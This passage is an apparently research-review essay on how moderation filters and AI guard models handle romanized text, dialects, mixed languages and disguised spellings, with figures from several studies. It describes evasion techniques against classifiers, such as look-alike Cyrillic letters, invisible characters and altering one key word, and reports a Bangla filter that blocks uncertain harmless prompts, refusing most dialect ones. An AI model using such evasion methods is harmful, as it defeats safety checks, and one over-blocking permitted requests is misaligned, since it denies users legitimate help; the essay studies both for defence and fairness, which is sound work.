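Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts, and used other language models to judge the answers. An appropriate answer meant a useful reply to a merely offensive prompt, and a refusal or a safe alternative for a more dangerous one. The share of appropriate answers fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in Latin letters. But Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, helped with fewer harmful requests in Latin letters. They also handled offensive prompts much worse, which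 suggests that they often didn't understand the text.

Romanization removes information, which may be part of the problem. Bangla script distinguishes long vowels from short ones and has several letters that people all romanize as "s". Romanized Bangla also has no standard spelling, so a model has to work out the intended word from context. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this is why models sometimes answered a different question.

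### Both kinds of error in eleven languages

A system that misses more harmful messages might also wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, so researchers need to measure both errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured both for five freely available systems, using test sentences written or checked by native speakers in eleven languages. Of these languages, only Hindi was romanized.

The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech on the surface, such as replies that quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. Both sets were therefore deliberately difficult, and the error rates would be lower in ordinary conversation. The table gives the share of harmless sentences that each system flagged, followed by the share of hateful sentences that it missed:

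| System | English | Arabic | Romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they matched nothing in romanized Hindi and flagged no harmless sentences. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanized Hindi than in any other language. An auditor who counted only false positives would conclude that these four systems treated romanized Hindi best, although each missed at least 40% of the hate in it.

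Larger guard models did better in most languages, but barely improved in Arabic or not at all in romanized Hindi. In English, AUC, the chance of scoring a hateful sentence above a harmless one, was 0.73 for the small Qwen3Guard, 0.84 for the large one and 0.87 for PolyGuard. In romanized Hindi it was 0.54 for all three, close to guessing. In Arabic it was 0.55 for the small model and 0.59 for both larger ones.

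Native speakers could judge these sentences. When the collections were made, individual speakers labeled them with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanized Hindi. For yes-or-no answers, balanced accuracy is comparable to AUC.

These results don't show how much of the problem comes from Latin letters. The researchers had no Hindi in Devanagari for comparison, and the guard models did almost as badly on Arabic. Developers also designed these models to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech, so a guard might reasonably pass a prejudiced remark that contains no request. That could account for some misses in every language, but it doesn't explain why the large Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hate in English and 77% in romanized Hindi.

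The paper argues that filters should judge what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than which words it contains. Its authors disclose a commercial interest in this argument. Two founded Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behavior in conversations, and the third is a senior adviser there. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and each system's outputs, so other researchers can check the figures.

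### How large a gap can chance produce?

A comparison of many languages will always have a best-served and a worst-served language, even if the filter treats them all equally. Suppose a filter makes mistakes on exactly 10% of messages from each of ten groups, and researchers test 100 messages per group. They might by chance find 6 mistakes in one group and 15 in another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated this situation 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups.

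A standard approximation gives the same answer:

expected gap ≈ *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true error rate, *n* is the number of messages tested per group, and *c* depends on the number of groups. For ten groups, *c* is about 3.08. When *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 100, the square root is 0.03, so the expected gap is about 9.2 percentage points. Testing four times as many messages halves the expected gap to 4.6 points. Comparing more groups increases it, because there are more chances for a group to have an unusually high or low error rate by luck.

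To check the gaps in the eleven-language test, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the results between languages and measured the gaps that appeared. They shuffled whole sentence templates, because sentences from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With only about 20 templates of hateful sentences per language, chance alone produced large gaps:

| Measurement | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance |
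|---|---|---|
| Hate missed, large Qwen3Guard | 68.6 points | 23.5 points |
| Hate missed, PolyGuard | 39.3 points | 12.7 points |
| Harmless sentences flagged, large Qwen3Guard | 11.2 points | 11.6 points |
| Harmless sentences flagged, PolyGuard | 12.3 points | 12.6 points |

The differences between languages in missed hate are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in false positives could be. This weakens the paper's conclusion that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate than in any language except romanized Hindi. The evidence for the extra misses is fairly strong, but chance could easily have put Arabic at the top for false positives.

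If one group's error rate is 20% and the others' is 10%, researchers would need about 200 messages per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the first group's rate is 15%, they would need about 800 per group. They would need this many harmless messages to compare false positives and as many harmful ones to compare misses.

### Sounding like a group and saying you belong to it

Nonstandard wording might also affect how cautiously a chatbot answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías compared users who stated their race or nationality with users who only wrote in a dialect. They asked two fairly small models to complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began by describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others gave the instruction in imitation African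 American English (AAE) or Singlish, an everyday variety of English in Singapore.

One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. These are the rates for the other, Gemma-3-12B, which answered 2,201 prompts under each condition:

| Prompt | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 28.9% |
| States that the user is white | 20.7% |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 18.8% |
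| Instruction in imitation AAE | 5.4% |
| Instruction in imitation Singlish | 0.8% |
| Standard English, no personal details | 4.5% |

Haq and Saldías describe the low refusal rates for dialect as a failure of the model's safety training. But the AAE instruction drew slightly more refusals than the plain one, and fewer only than prompts that stated an identity. The Singlish instruction did draw fewer refusals than the plain one. Even stating a white identity raised the rate from 4.5% to 20.7%, so much of the increase may come from adding a personal introduction to a simple task. The further rise to 28.9% for Black users is stronger evidence of an effect of race.

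Most of these "refusals" had little to do with safety. Of the 1,743, only 38 were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were requests for clarification, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Users who state that they are Black could reasonably be annoyed by the extra questions, but the questions aren't evidence that the model treated these users as dangerous.

Answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly more negative about the people or groups they described, compared with the original Wikipedia text. The researchers interpret this as weaker protection from unpleasant content. But sometimes the less guarded answer was simply more informative, such as when it mentioned that a politician had gone to prison.

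The dialect text was artificial. The researchers drafted it with help from a language model and checked it against descriptions of AAE and Singlish, so the experiment didn't require an AAE speaker to write "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this." They used only one instruction per dialect, followed by the opening of a sentence in standard English. The tasks were also harmless, so the results can't show whether a chatbot protects dialect speakers less well when a conversation becomes dangerous.

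### A filter that caught mixed and romanized text

Unfamiliar writing doesn't always lead to more misses. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial filter, on 2,332 messages about bullying and five kinds of scam, exploitation and gambling harm. Some were in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and others in Ukrainian written in Latin letters. The harmless messages included difficult ones, such as a bank's real warning about fraud.

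| Language | Messages | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian mixed with Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian mixed with English | 85 | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 83 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

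The filter caught mixed and romanized text at least as often as English. The groups are too small to show that it was better at Surzhyk, but a large drop is unlikely for messages of this kind, since the 95% confidence interval for Ukrainian in Latin letters runs from 87.7% to 99.6%. The fairest comparison used the 238 translated messages, which had the same content in both languages. The filter was right only in English for four and only in Ukrainian for seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

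The results might be worse on real messages, because language models wrote all of the test messages. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all of them, and the filter caught 93.6% of Claude's harmful messages and 89.5% of Gemini's. It caught only 19 of 28 harmful English messages (67.9%) written by a third model, Qwen. Surzhyk written by a language model may also be more regular than the Surzhyk in a teenager's group chat. Tuzhykov had planned to include messages written by people but ran out of time.

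Tuteliq had an interest in the outcome here too. It engaged ImproveIT Solutions, which commissioned and funded the audit, and gave Tuzhykov free access to the filter. Tuzhykov reports that Tuteliq could correct factual errors but had no control over the conclusions.

Even if the results hold, they don't contradict those for romanized Bangla. Tuzhykov sent each message to a detector for the relevant harm, such as romance scams. The models in the Bangla test had to recognize any kind of harm, which is probably harder. Scams may also remain recognizable in mixed language because mixing languages is unlikely to accidentally hide a request for money or a password.

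The speaker's role made more difference to what the filter caught. It caught 95.1% of messages from people doing harm but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm to someone else. A child who reports in perfect English that a friend is being bullied might get less help than one who receives a threat in Surzhyk. Tuteliq offers settings for places where people report harm, but these tests didn't use them.

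### Why do systems err in different directions?

A word list mostly misses harm in unfamiliar writing, because it flags only what it contains. A toxicity classifier can err either way, because it scores every text, even text it can hardly interpret. In the eleven-language test, the classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 for all languages passed the typical harmless sentence in French and flagged it in Portuguese. This may help explain why AAE speakers have a different problem from people who write romanized Bangla. Classifiers' training data contained many AAE words, often in tweets that annotators had labeled abusive. Training data probably contained much less romanized Bangla, so models may not have learned any associations with it, right or wrong.

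Most of the language models and guards in these tests tended to let through harmful content they didn't recognize. Llama Guard 3 was an exception, because romanized Bangla made it flag many safe prompts. Nobody has established why.

Developers can also set a system to block whatever it is unsure about. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a Bangla filter that estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, safe, or safe but sensitive. It blocks a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 43%, or if no label's probability exceeds 55%, even when "safe" is the most likely label. Four systems, each pairing the filter with a different chatbot, refused 33% to 40% of harmless prompts in standard Bangla, 43% to 47% of those with noisy spelling, and 61% to 73% of those in regional dialects.

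Hassan and Hossain conclude that the filter treats dialect and noisy spelling as uncertain, but the evidence is thin. The test had only 28 harmless dialect prompts. These came from a hate speech collection and were not versions of the standard prompts, so their subject matter may have made them look more dangerous. The noisy prompts did match the standard ones, but in the largest comparison the difference was three prompts out of 30. Romanized prompts fared no worse than standard ones.

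Changing the threshold can't fix a system that barely distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.54 on romanized Hindi, the system flags almost as large a share of harmless messages as of hateful ones, wherever the threshold is set. Lowering it to catch more hate also flags more harmless messages, and raising it to spare harmless messages lets more hate through. People who write romanized Hindi are affected either way, since they send many of the harmless messages and are likely to be the ones reading the hate.

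Better training data can reduce both missed unsafe prompts and false flags. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested guard models on 665 Taiwanese prompts, mostly real text from a chatbot and an online forum, with local slang and a mixture of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts (44%) but flagged 14 of the 532 safe ones (2.6%). About 69% of the misses used a local style of gossipy question that sounds casual but often carries an insult. After further training on 16,267 Taiwanese examples, the model missed 6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 0.2% of the safe ones.

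The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The training and test prompts came from the same collection and were labeled through the same process, so the model learned the annotators' standards as well as the slang. The safe prompts were also fairly easy, because Chu and colleagues chose ones that existing filters scored as low in toxicity. The test was therefore less likely to include harmless Taiwanese jokes that those filters mistook for abuse.

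## What in a message separates evasion from habit?

Better training data can help a filter understand a nonstandard spelling, but an operator that punishes evasion also has to work out why the writer used it. The type of change is a poor guide. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, sorted the changes they found in public Facebook posts and in earlier research into ten types. The list deliberately mixes intentional changes with unintentional ones, because both can confuse a filter. Here are six of the types, with the researchers' examples and some innocent explanations:

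| Change | Example | Who might write it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a neighboring key | "plwase" | Someone typing on a small screen |
| Swapping letters | "plaese" | A dyslexic writer |
| Dropping or repeating vowels | "pls", "likee" | Someone saving time or adding emphasis |
| Using accented letters | "pleãse" | Someone who likes decorative lettering |
| Putting spaces between letters | "l i k e" | Someone stressing a word |
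| Putting invisible characters between letters | "like" (looks unchanged) | Someone pasting text from a badly formatted document |

A single message contains four other cues: which words the writer altered, whether other people ordinarily write them that way, which characters the writer used, and whether the rest of the message fits the suspected meaning.

### Which words did the writer alter?

An evader has to disguise only the words that a filter might react to, and disguising more would make the message harder to read. A habitual writer usually changes ordinary words too, like the Hindi speaker who shortened "do" and "not" in a question about pregnancy. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two people each write a 20-word message containing two sensitive words:

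| Writer | Ordinary words altered | Sensitive words altered |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 8 of 18 (44%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Evader | 0 of 18 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

A habitual writer alters sensitive and ordinary words at about the same rate, while an evader alters only the sensitive ones. In a message with two altered sensitive words and 18 unaltered ordinary ones, the ordinary words are better evidence of evasion than the sensitive ones. A habitual writer with a 44% chance of altering any given word would alter both sensitive words about one time in five, but would leave all 18 ordinary words alone only about once in 40,000 messages.

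That calculation doesn't help with people who normally use standard spelling but make occasional typos. If a 20-word message contains two sensitive words and the writer misspells two words at random, the chance that they are exactly the sensitive ones is 1 in 190. Among a million such messages, that would happen by accident in more than 5,000. With one typo and one sensitive word, the chance is 1 in 20.

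Evaders have good reason to be selective. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked three people to imagine that they wanted to get 100 hateful tweets past a filter, and to pick the three words in each that they would alter first. Their choices and rankings agreed fairly well (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then altered words in other tweets from the same collection and measured how much worse 12 hate speech detectors did. The scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of hateful tweets caught:

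| Words altered | Average fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| One random word | 3% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One word of the kind people chose | 13% |
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |

Altering one well-chosen word did nearly as much damage as altering almost everything. But the three people were only pretending to be evaders, and they had to pick exactly three words per tweet. The study therefore shows which words people expect a filter to react to, but not that real evaders leave the other words unchanged.

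The pattern is less clear in data from real users. The Chinese video creators in Zhao's study usually left even words about killing unaltered, and they disguised some words, such as "first", that would look ordinary to a moderator with a list of slurs and drug names.

Other writers alter far more than they need to. Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, collected 90,788 tweets in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a similar-looking Latin one in an offensive English word. The tweets contained an average of about 17 non-Latin characters each, not counting emoji, which is more than disguising a word or two would take. In 1,000 of these tweets, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found 982 different altered words, including "apple". Many must have been everyday words, because about 93% of the tweets in a separate collection contained at least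 one of them. A test for selectivity would class many of these writers as habitual. Some may have been using decorative lettering, but others may have run the whole message through software that swaps the letters, which takes less effort than choosing words.

The test would also flag many people who aren't evading anything. Someone who types "f\*\*k" to spare their readers alters one sensitive word and nothing else, as an evader would. A Black user does the same when they write the n-word with an "-a", a habitual spelling of a word that filters target, in a message that otherwise uses standard spelling. Someone quoting another person's disguised word produces the same pattern.

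Writers also respell words selectively for emphasis. Nakwijit and Purver (2022), in *Misspelling Semantics in Thai*, had Thai speakers label the misspellings in 3,000 social media messages as intentional or unintentional. They labeled up to 86% as intentional, mostly words that express feeling. People stretched words to strengthen them, and lengthened a vowel in a rude word, which the researchers interpret as a way to make it less offensive. Filters check for many of the same emotional and rude words, so a writer who respells them for effect can look like an evader. The intentional label also covered words shortened to save typing, so it includes much more than evasion, which the researchers mention but saw too rarely to analyze.

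Comparing 8 of 18 with 1 of 2 requires deciding which words are altered, and people disagree about this. *MoNoise* (2017), a system for converting informal text to standard spelling, cites agreement of 0.59 between annotators doing that task, on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions. One annotator might count "lol" as altered and another as normal, which could change the result for a short message.

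### Do other people ordinarily write it that way?

A spelling that a community uses in everyday messages needs no special explanation. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) classes "doin", for example, as g-dropping, a type of spelling that reflects pronunciation. The same pattern produces "workin" and "talkin". A moderator who only checked spellings against a list would be suspicious of a rarer verb spelled this way. Checking for the pattern is fairer because it works for almost any verb. Similarly, someone who knows that "7" stands for ح in Arabizi can recognize a word they have never seen in Latin letters.

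Under this cue, some people who would be flagged for selectivity no longer look evasive. "F\*\*k" is an established polite spelling, and the n-word with an "-a" is an established spelling in AAE.

Some evidence suggests that people judge recurring forms consistently. The Thai annotators agreed only moderately on whether misspellings were intentional, but they tended to label a misspelling the same way each time if it appeared more than five times. A moderator judging a one-off spelling has no earlier labels to consult.

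A rule that treated unattested spellings as suspicious would most harm the people whose spellings are least common. Dyslexic writers may spell a word in a way nobody else does, new slang is unattested when it first appears, and small dialects may have too little text online to check against. Learners' errors are often more regular than they look. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, notes that some misspellings reveal the writer's native language, so "broblem" may be common among Arabic speakers even if it is rare in English as a whole. A platform therefore has to compare the sender with people who write similarly, and it may not be able to identify them.

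Evaders can benefit from the same rule, because disguised spellings that work spread to other users. "Seggs" and many disguised slurs are now well attested. A useful record would therefore show how often people use a form and whether they use it where nothing would block the standard spelling.

Lists of known disguises have the opposite problem, as they can contain ordinary words. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) describes a tool that collects altered spellings from social media by grouping words that sound or look alike. The tool treats "maim" and "mam" as versions of each other. A filter that used such a list unchecked could mistake "mam", meaning mother, for a disguised spelling of "maim".

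### Are the characters unusual?

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters and many letters that look like Latin ones but have different numbers, such as the Cyrillic "а". Someone typing English on an ordinary keyboard would rarely produce either kind by accident, so a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English insult looks like stronger evidence of a deliberate change than a missing vowel does.

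Two annotators read a random sample of 700 tweets containing Cyrillic look-alike letters and labeled 98% offensive and 40% hate speech. But Cooper and colleagues had found the tweets by searching for disguised versions of 41 offensive words, so nearly all were bound to contain one. The 40% can't be applied to look-alike letters in general, and even in this collection most of the tweets weren't hate speech. The search list also included "gay" and "queer", which many people use to describe themselves.

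People have ordinary reasons to use look-alike letters. Di Cristofaro's *Data interference* (2025), a paper on how software counts words, gives the example "No matter what, love is LOVE!", with the last word in special characters that imitate a different typeface. Such lettering is widespread on social media, where people and brands use it for style. Bilingual writers can also type look-alikes by mistake. On a standard Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic "с" is on the same key as the Latin "c", so someone who forgets to switch layouts before typing "c" will see nothing wrong.

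Invisible characters are even easier to misjudge, because some languages need them. In verbs such as "miravam" ("I go"), standard Persian spelling puts a zero-width non-joiner after "mi" to keep the letters on either side from connecting as they normally would, without adding a visible space. In several Indic scripts, invisible joiners help determine whether neighboring consonants merge into one shape. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains such a joiner.

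One of the ten changes on the Facebook list is putting an invisible character between the letters of a word. Bhalerao and colleagues call it a zero-width space, but the Unicode code point they give, U+200C, is the zero-width non-joiner, which Persian spelling uses. A filter that treated every U+200C as evasion would therefore flag much correctly spelled Persian.

Some emoji also contain invisible characters. The emoji of two women kissing consists of eight characters: two women, a heart, a kiss mark, three zero-width joiners, and an invisible character that makes the heart display as a picture. According to Unicode's emoji standard, which Di Cristofaro quotes, software should show joined emoji as a single image if it has one and as separate emoji if it doesn't. The sender chooses one picture from a menu and has no reason to know about the joiners. A filter that only counted invisible characters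 would find four in this emoji and none in a plain smiley.

A fairer rule would consider where a character appears. A zero-width joiner between two emoji is normal, as is a zero-width non-joiner in a Persian verb, but neither has any use between every two letters of an English word. A message that switches from English to Russian between words is probably bilingual, while mixing the two alphabets within a single word is more unusual. Even then, the character may have come from software rather than the writer, as was presumably the case with the non-breaking spaces in the Czech schoolchildren's essays.

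The rule also misses evasion that uses ordinary characters, such as "unalive", which contains only plain Latin letters. Arabizi and leet-speak both use the digit "3", so the character alone can't show whether someone is writing in Arabic or disguising an English word.

### Does the rest of the message fit?

An altered word can have several possible readings. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) gives the example of "stupd", which could be "stupid" with a letter missing or "stud" with one added. The surrounding words usually show which is meant. In "tired asl", for example, "asl" can only be the Chicago slang for "as hell", not the old chat-room question.

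Context can reveal a disguised word when the other cues don't. Nakwijit and Purver report that the Thai web forum Pantip censors a rude word used to tell people to mind their own business. Users replace it with the similarly spelled word for "taro", a root vegetable. Because "taro" is a standard word written in standard letters, the best clue is that a root vegetable makes no sense in the sentence, whereas it would in a recipe.

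The surrounding text can help recover the letters that look-alike characters replaced. Cooper and colleagues replaced every non-Latin character in the 700 annotated tweets with a blank and had GPT-4o mini fill in the missing letters using only the remaining text. This raised the tweets' similarity to versions that people had restored by hand from 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

Working out which word a writer meant doesn't explain why they altered it. Suppose a player types "k1ll it" when a monster appears. The context makes it almost certain that the word is "kill", but the player may have spelled it that way for years. A threat written in someone's everyday dialect also fits its context, even though the spelling is habitual. Context is good for telling a disguised word from a coincidence, and it can show whether the message is harmful, but it is much weaker evidence of whether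 the writer meant to evade a filter.

This cue also works only if the system understands the rest of the message. Guard models that could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless ones in romanized Hindi are unlikely to be able to judge whether an odd word fits there. A reviewer who doesn't know AAE might likewise find "asl" puzzling even in context. The cue is therefore least useful for some of the people whose spelling most needs a sympathetic reading.

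### Have researchers tested these cues on habitual writers?

Much of the research on altered text asks whether a system can still detect harm, or whether it can find the altered words. Neither question is the same as whether it can tell an evader from someone with unusual spelling. Three of the main efforts show how far the tests are from that problem:

| Work | What the test altered | Separate results for dialect or romanized text |
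|---|---|---|
| Bhalerao and colleagues | Every word of more than two letters in English Facebook posts | None |
| Ye and colleagues | One important word in each toxic English comment | None |
| Huertas-García and colleagues | Keywords in text from five European languages | None |

Bhalerao and colleagues wanted to detect "engagement bait", posts that push people to like or share them. They used software to make a randomly chosen change to nearly every word in the test posts, which lowered one classifier's AUC from 0.76 to 0.63 before they tried any repairs. This is a severe test of how well a classifier copes with odd spelling, but it can't test selectivity because the software altered sensitive and ordinary words alike. The original posts were a random sample of public English posts, so some probably contained dialect, but the paper gives no separate figures for those.

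NoisyHate is more realistic in one respect, because its altered spellings came from real social media users. Ye and colleagues took comments from a news commenting platform, found the word in each that most affected a toxicity classifier, and replaced it with a spelling that people had used elsewhere. Crowdworkers checked the results and kept 1,339 sentences. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective recognized 81% of the original comments as toxic and 67% of the altered ones.

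Those figures measure how often filters miss toxic comments. They can't show how often filters flag harmless writers, because every comment in the collection is toxic, and a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Ye and colleagues also removed sentences containing nonstandard English words before they began, which made the altered word easy to isolate but excluded the writers a filter might confuse with evaders. People invented the altered spellings, but software decided where to put them, so the sentences aren't evidence that evaders are selective about which words they alter.

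Not all of the spellings were meant to evade a filter. The instructions to the crowdworkers list three purposes for altering a word: avoiding a platform's filter, attracting attention (as in "brooooooo") and making a joke or meme (as in "repubLIEcan"). The collection doesn't record which purpose each original writer had. A model trained to recognize these spellings would learn how people alter words, but not which alterations were meant to avoid a filter.

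*Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) presents the most direct attempt to detect disguise. Its model marks each altered word in a text and identifies the technique, such as replacing letters with symbols, inserting punctuation or reversing syllables. Because no suitable labeled dataset existed, the researchers built one from news commentary, web pages, TED talks and Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German. Software picked out and altered up to five of the words most important to each text's meaning. The best model achieved an F1 of 0.88 overall and 0.81 in English.

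This is good evidence that software can find the alterations it was trained to find. But the training labels treat every altered word as camouflage, so the model could not learn from them that some people write this way out of habit. The paper acknowledges that leet-speak, such as "n00bz", is now mainly associated with online gamers. The model might well mark "n00bz" or "7abibi" as camouflage, and no result in the paper shows how often it would. Scores were slightly lower for Wikipedia and web pages than for news and talks, possibly because Wikipedia and web pages contain more web addresses, code and formulas. Ordinary uses of symbols may therefore already cause some confusion.

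Some newer collections include harmless altered text. *ContiGuard* (2026) applies the same changes to toxic and non-toxic texts so that a detector can't succeed just by checking whether a text has been altered. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs neutral and toxic Korean sentences and provides a disguised version of each. A detector trained on such data should be less likely to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm, which should also help habitual writers. Still, researchers made these harmless texts by adding evaders' tricks. A neutral sentence with a symbol inserted in a word is a poor substitute for a message from someone who writes "iont" or "7abibi" every day, and a detector could correctly allow the neutral sentence but still flag the everyday message.

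## Can a writer's history or reaction to a block reveal intent?

A platform usually has more evidence than one message. It may know how the sender normally spells, what the message was replying to, and what the sender typed after a filter blocked an earlier attempt. It may also need to know what the sender meant in order to apply its own rules. For example, TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content that "intends to" attack people, and Instagram may allow a hateful post if someone shares it to challenge it, but asks them to make that purpose clear.

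*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) compares rules like these with research on detecting hate speech and cyberbullying. In 20 of the 42 papers it examined that introduced datasets, the guidance for annotators mentioned intent, and in 15 of the 42 the annotators received some context, such as the rest of the conversation. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target. Among 168 papers on detection software, the most common kind of extra information was data about the user, which only 16 papers used.

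Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators more context, building models that use context and explain their decisions, and combining software with user reports. They also suggest that platforms ask people their purpose before they post. The rules they examined mostly concern intent to harm, which is separate from intent to evade a filter, but a platform has to infer either one from what people do.

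### Labels that record someone else's guess

To test whether a method can detect intent, researchers need messages whose intent they already know. They usually have an outsider's guess instead. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators describe what the writers of 1,275 difficult chatbot prompts were trying to achieve. The researchers then trained guard models on these descriptions as well as on labels for harm. The best model had a higher average score across five safety tests than any other system compared, so the descriptions are useful. But the annotators inferred intent from the prompts alone, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only 0.55, where 0 is chance.

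Research on sarcasm gives some idea of how badly readers can misjudge a writer's intent. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three ordinary ones that they had posted, with an explanation of the sarcasm. When other people labeled the tweets, their F1 against the writers' own labels was 0.62. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared other people's emotion labels with the writers' own for 729 social media posts. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, other annotators scored 0.28, and language models scored 0.40. These scores are lower partly because there were 28 labels to choose from.

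Researchers could build a similar collection for altered spellings by asking people to contribute messages they had respelled, explain why, and give the spelling they would have used without a filter. People would probably be more honest about why they wrote "seggs" than about why they respelled a threat.

Questioning people when they post is less reliable, because they may lose the post or the account if they give the wrong answer. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) proposes software that questions accounts to uncover hidden aims. The paper uses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its categories of intent came from a language model and human annotators who had read the posts.

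### The writer's own earlier spelling

If someone has written "kill" 20 times with its usual spelling and switches to "k1ll" the day after a filter blocks one of their messages, they are probably avoiding the filter, though perhaps in a harmless chat about a video game. Someone who has written "k1ll" for years is probably following a habit. Checking a writer's past spelling could protect people who would be misjudged on a single message, such as a dyslexic writer whose spellings no community shares.

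Checking a writer's history for an unusual spelling requires many examples. If someone used the spelling one time in ten, there would be a 12% chance of not finding it in 20 uses of the word (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). It would take 29 uses to bring that chance below 5%. Few people use filtered words that often, so the platform would have to rely on how they spell other words.

Researchers have more often used history to estimate how abusive a person is. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) subtracts a user's abusive comments from their other comments and divides by the total, so someone with 20 abusive comments out of 100 gets a score of 0.6. Because the calculation uses a list of abusive words, someone who often uses a reclaimed slur might get a low score without having abused anyone.

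A writer's history can predict intent, at least for sarcasm. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) used people's earlier tweets to predict whether a new one was sarcastic, without giving the model the new tweet. The best F1 was 0.92 when writers had marked their own sarcasm with a hashtag, but 0.55 when outsiders had supplied the labels. Part of that gap may arise because 56% of the tweets in the first dataset were sarcastic, compared with 27% in the second, and F1 tends to be higher when the thing being detected is common.

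A model that isn't given the new tweet is in effect predicting what kind of person wrote it. If it were used to detect evasion, it would give the same answer for a person's disguised insult and for their harmless joke a minute later. Comparing the spellings in a new message with the person's usual ones is fairer because it tests whether that message is unusual for them.

People also change how they write with their audience and mood. The Scottish football fan whose tweets Tatman examined used Scottish spellings far more often in insulting replies than in other replies. If a platform learned his habits from the friendly replies, his insults would look deliberately disguised. A teenager may write standard English to a teacher and "ard" to friends, so a platform would need to compare messages sent to similar audiences.

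A long history can also make evasion look like habit, as when someone has consistently written "unalive" for five years to avoid a filter. The undisguised narration in the Chinese videos that Zhao studied was a better basis for comparison than a writer's history, but most text messages have nothing like it.

Some accounts have no useful history. A new account may belong to a newcomer or to someone returning after a ban. Stewart and colleagues suspected the latter of some apparent newcomers in their study of eating-disorder hashtags. On a shared account, such as a family's or a newsroom's, a sudden change in spelling may only mean that someone else is typing.

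### The conversation around the message

Some messages are hard to judge without the conversation around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. A friendly exchange between roommates would make the joke obvious. The conversation can also show whether other people use the same odd spellings, though they may all have adopted them to avoid the same filter.

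*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on about 153,000 Twitter replies. The classifiers were substantially better at identifying abusive replies when they had information from the tweet being replied to, especially its content. Information about the account that posted that tweet didn't help. The labels came from Perspective, which people had checked and found reasonably accurate. But the experiment mainly shows that the earlier tweet helps predict how Perspective will label the reply, and it didn't test intent.

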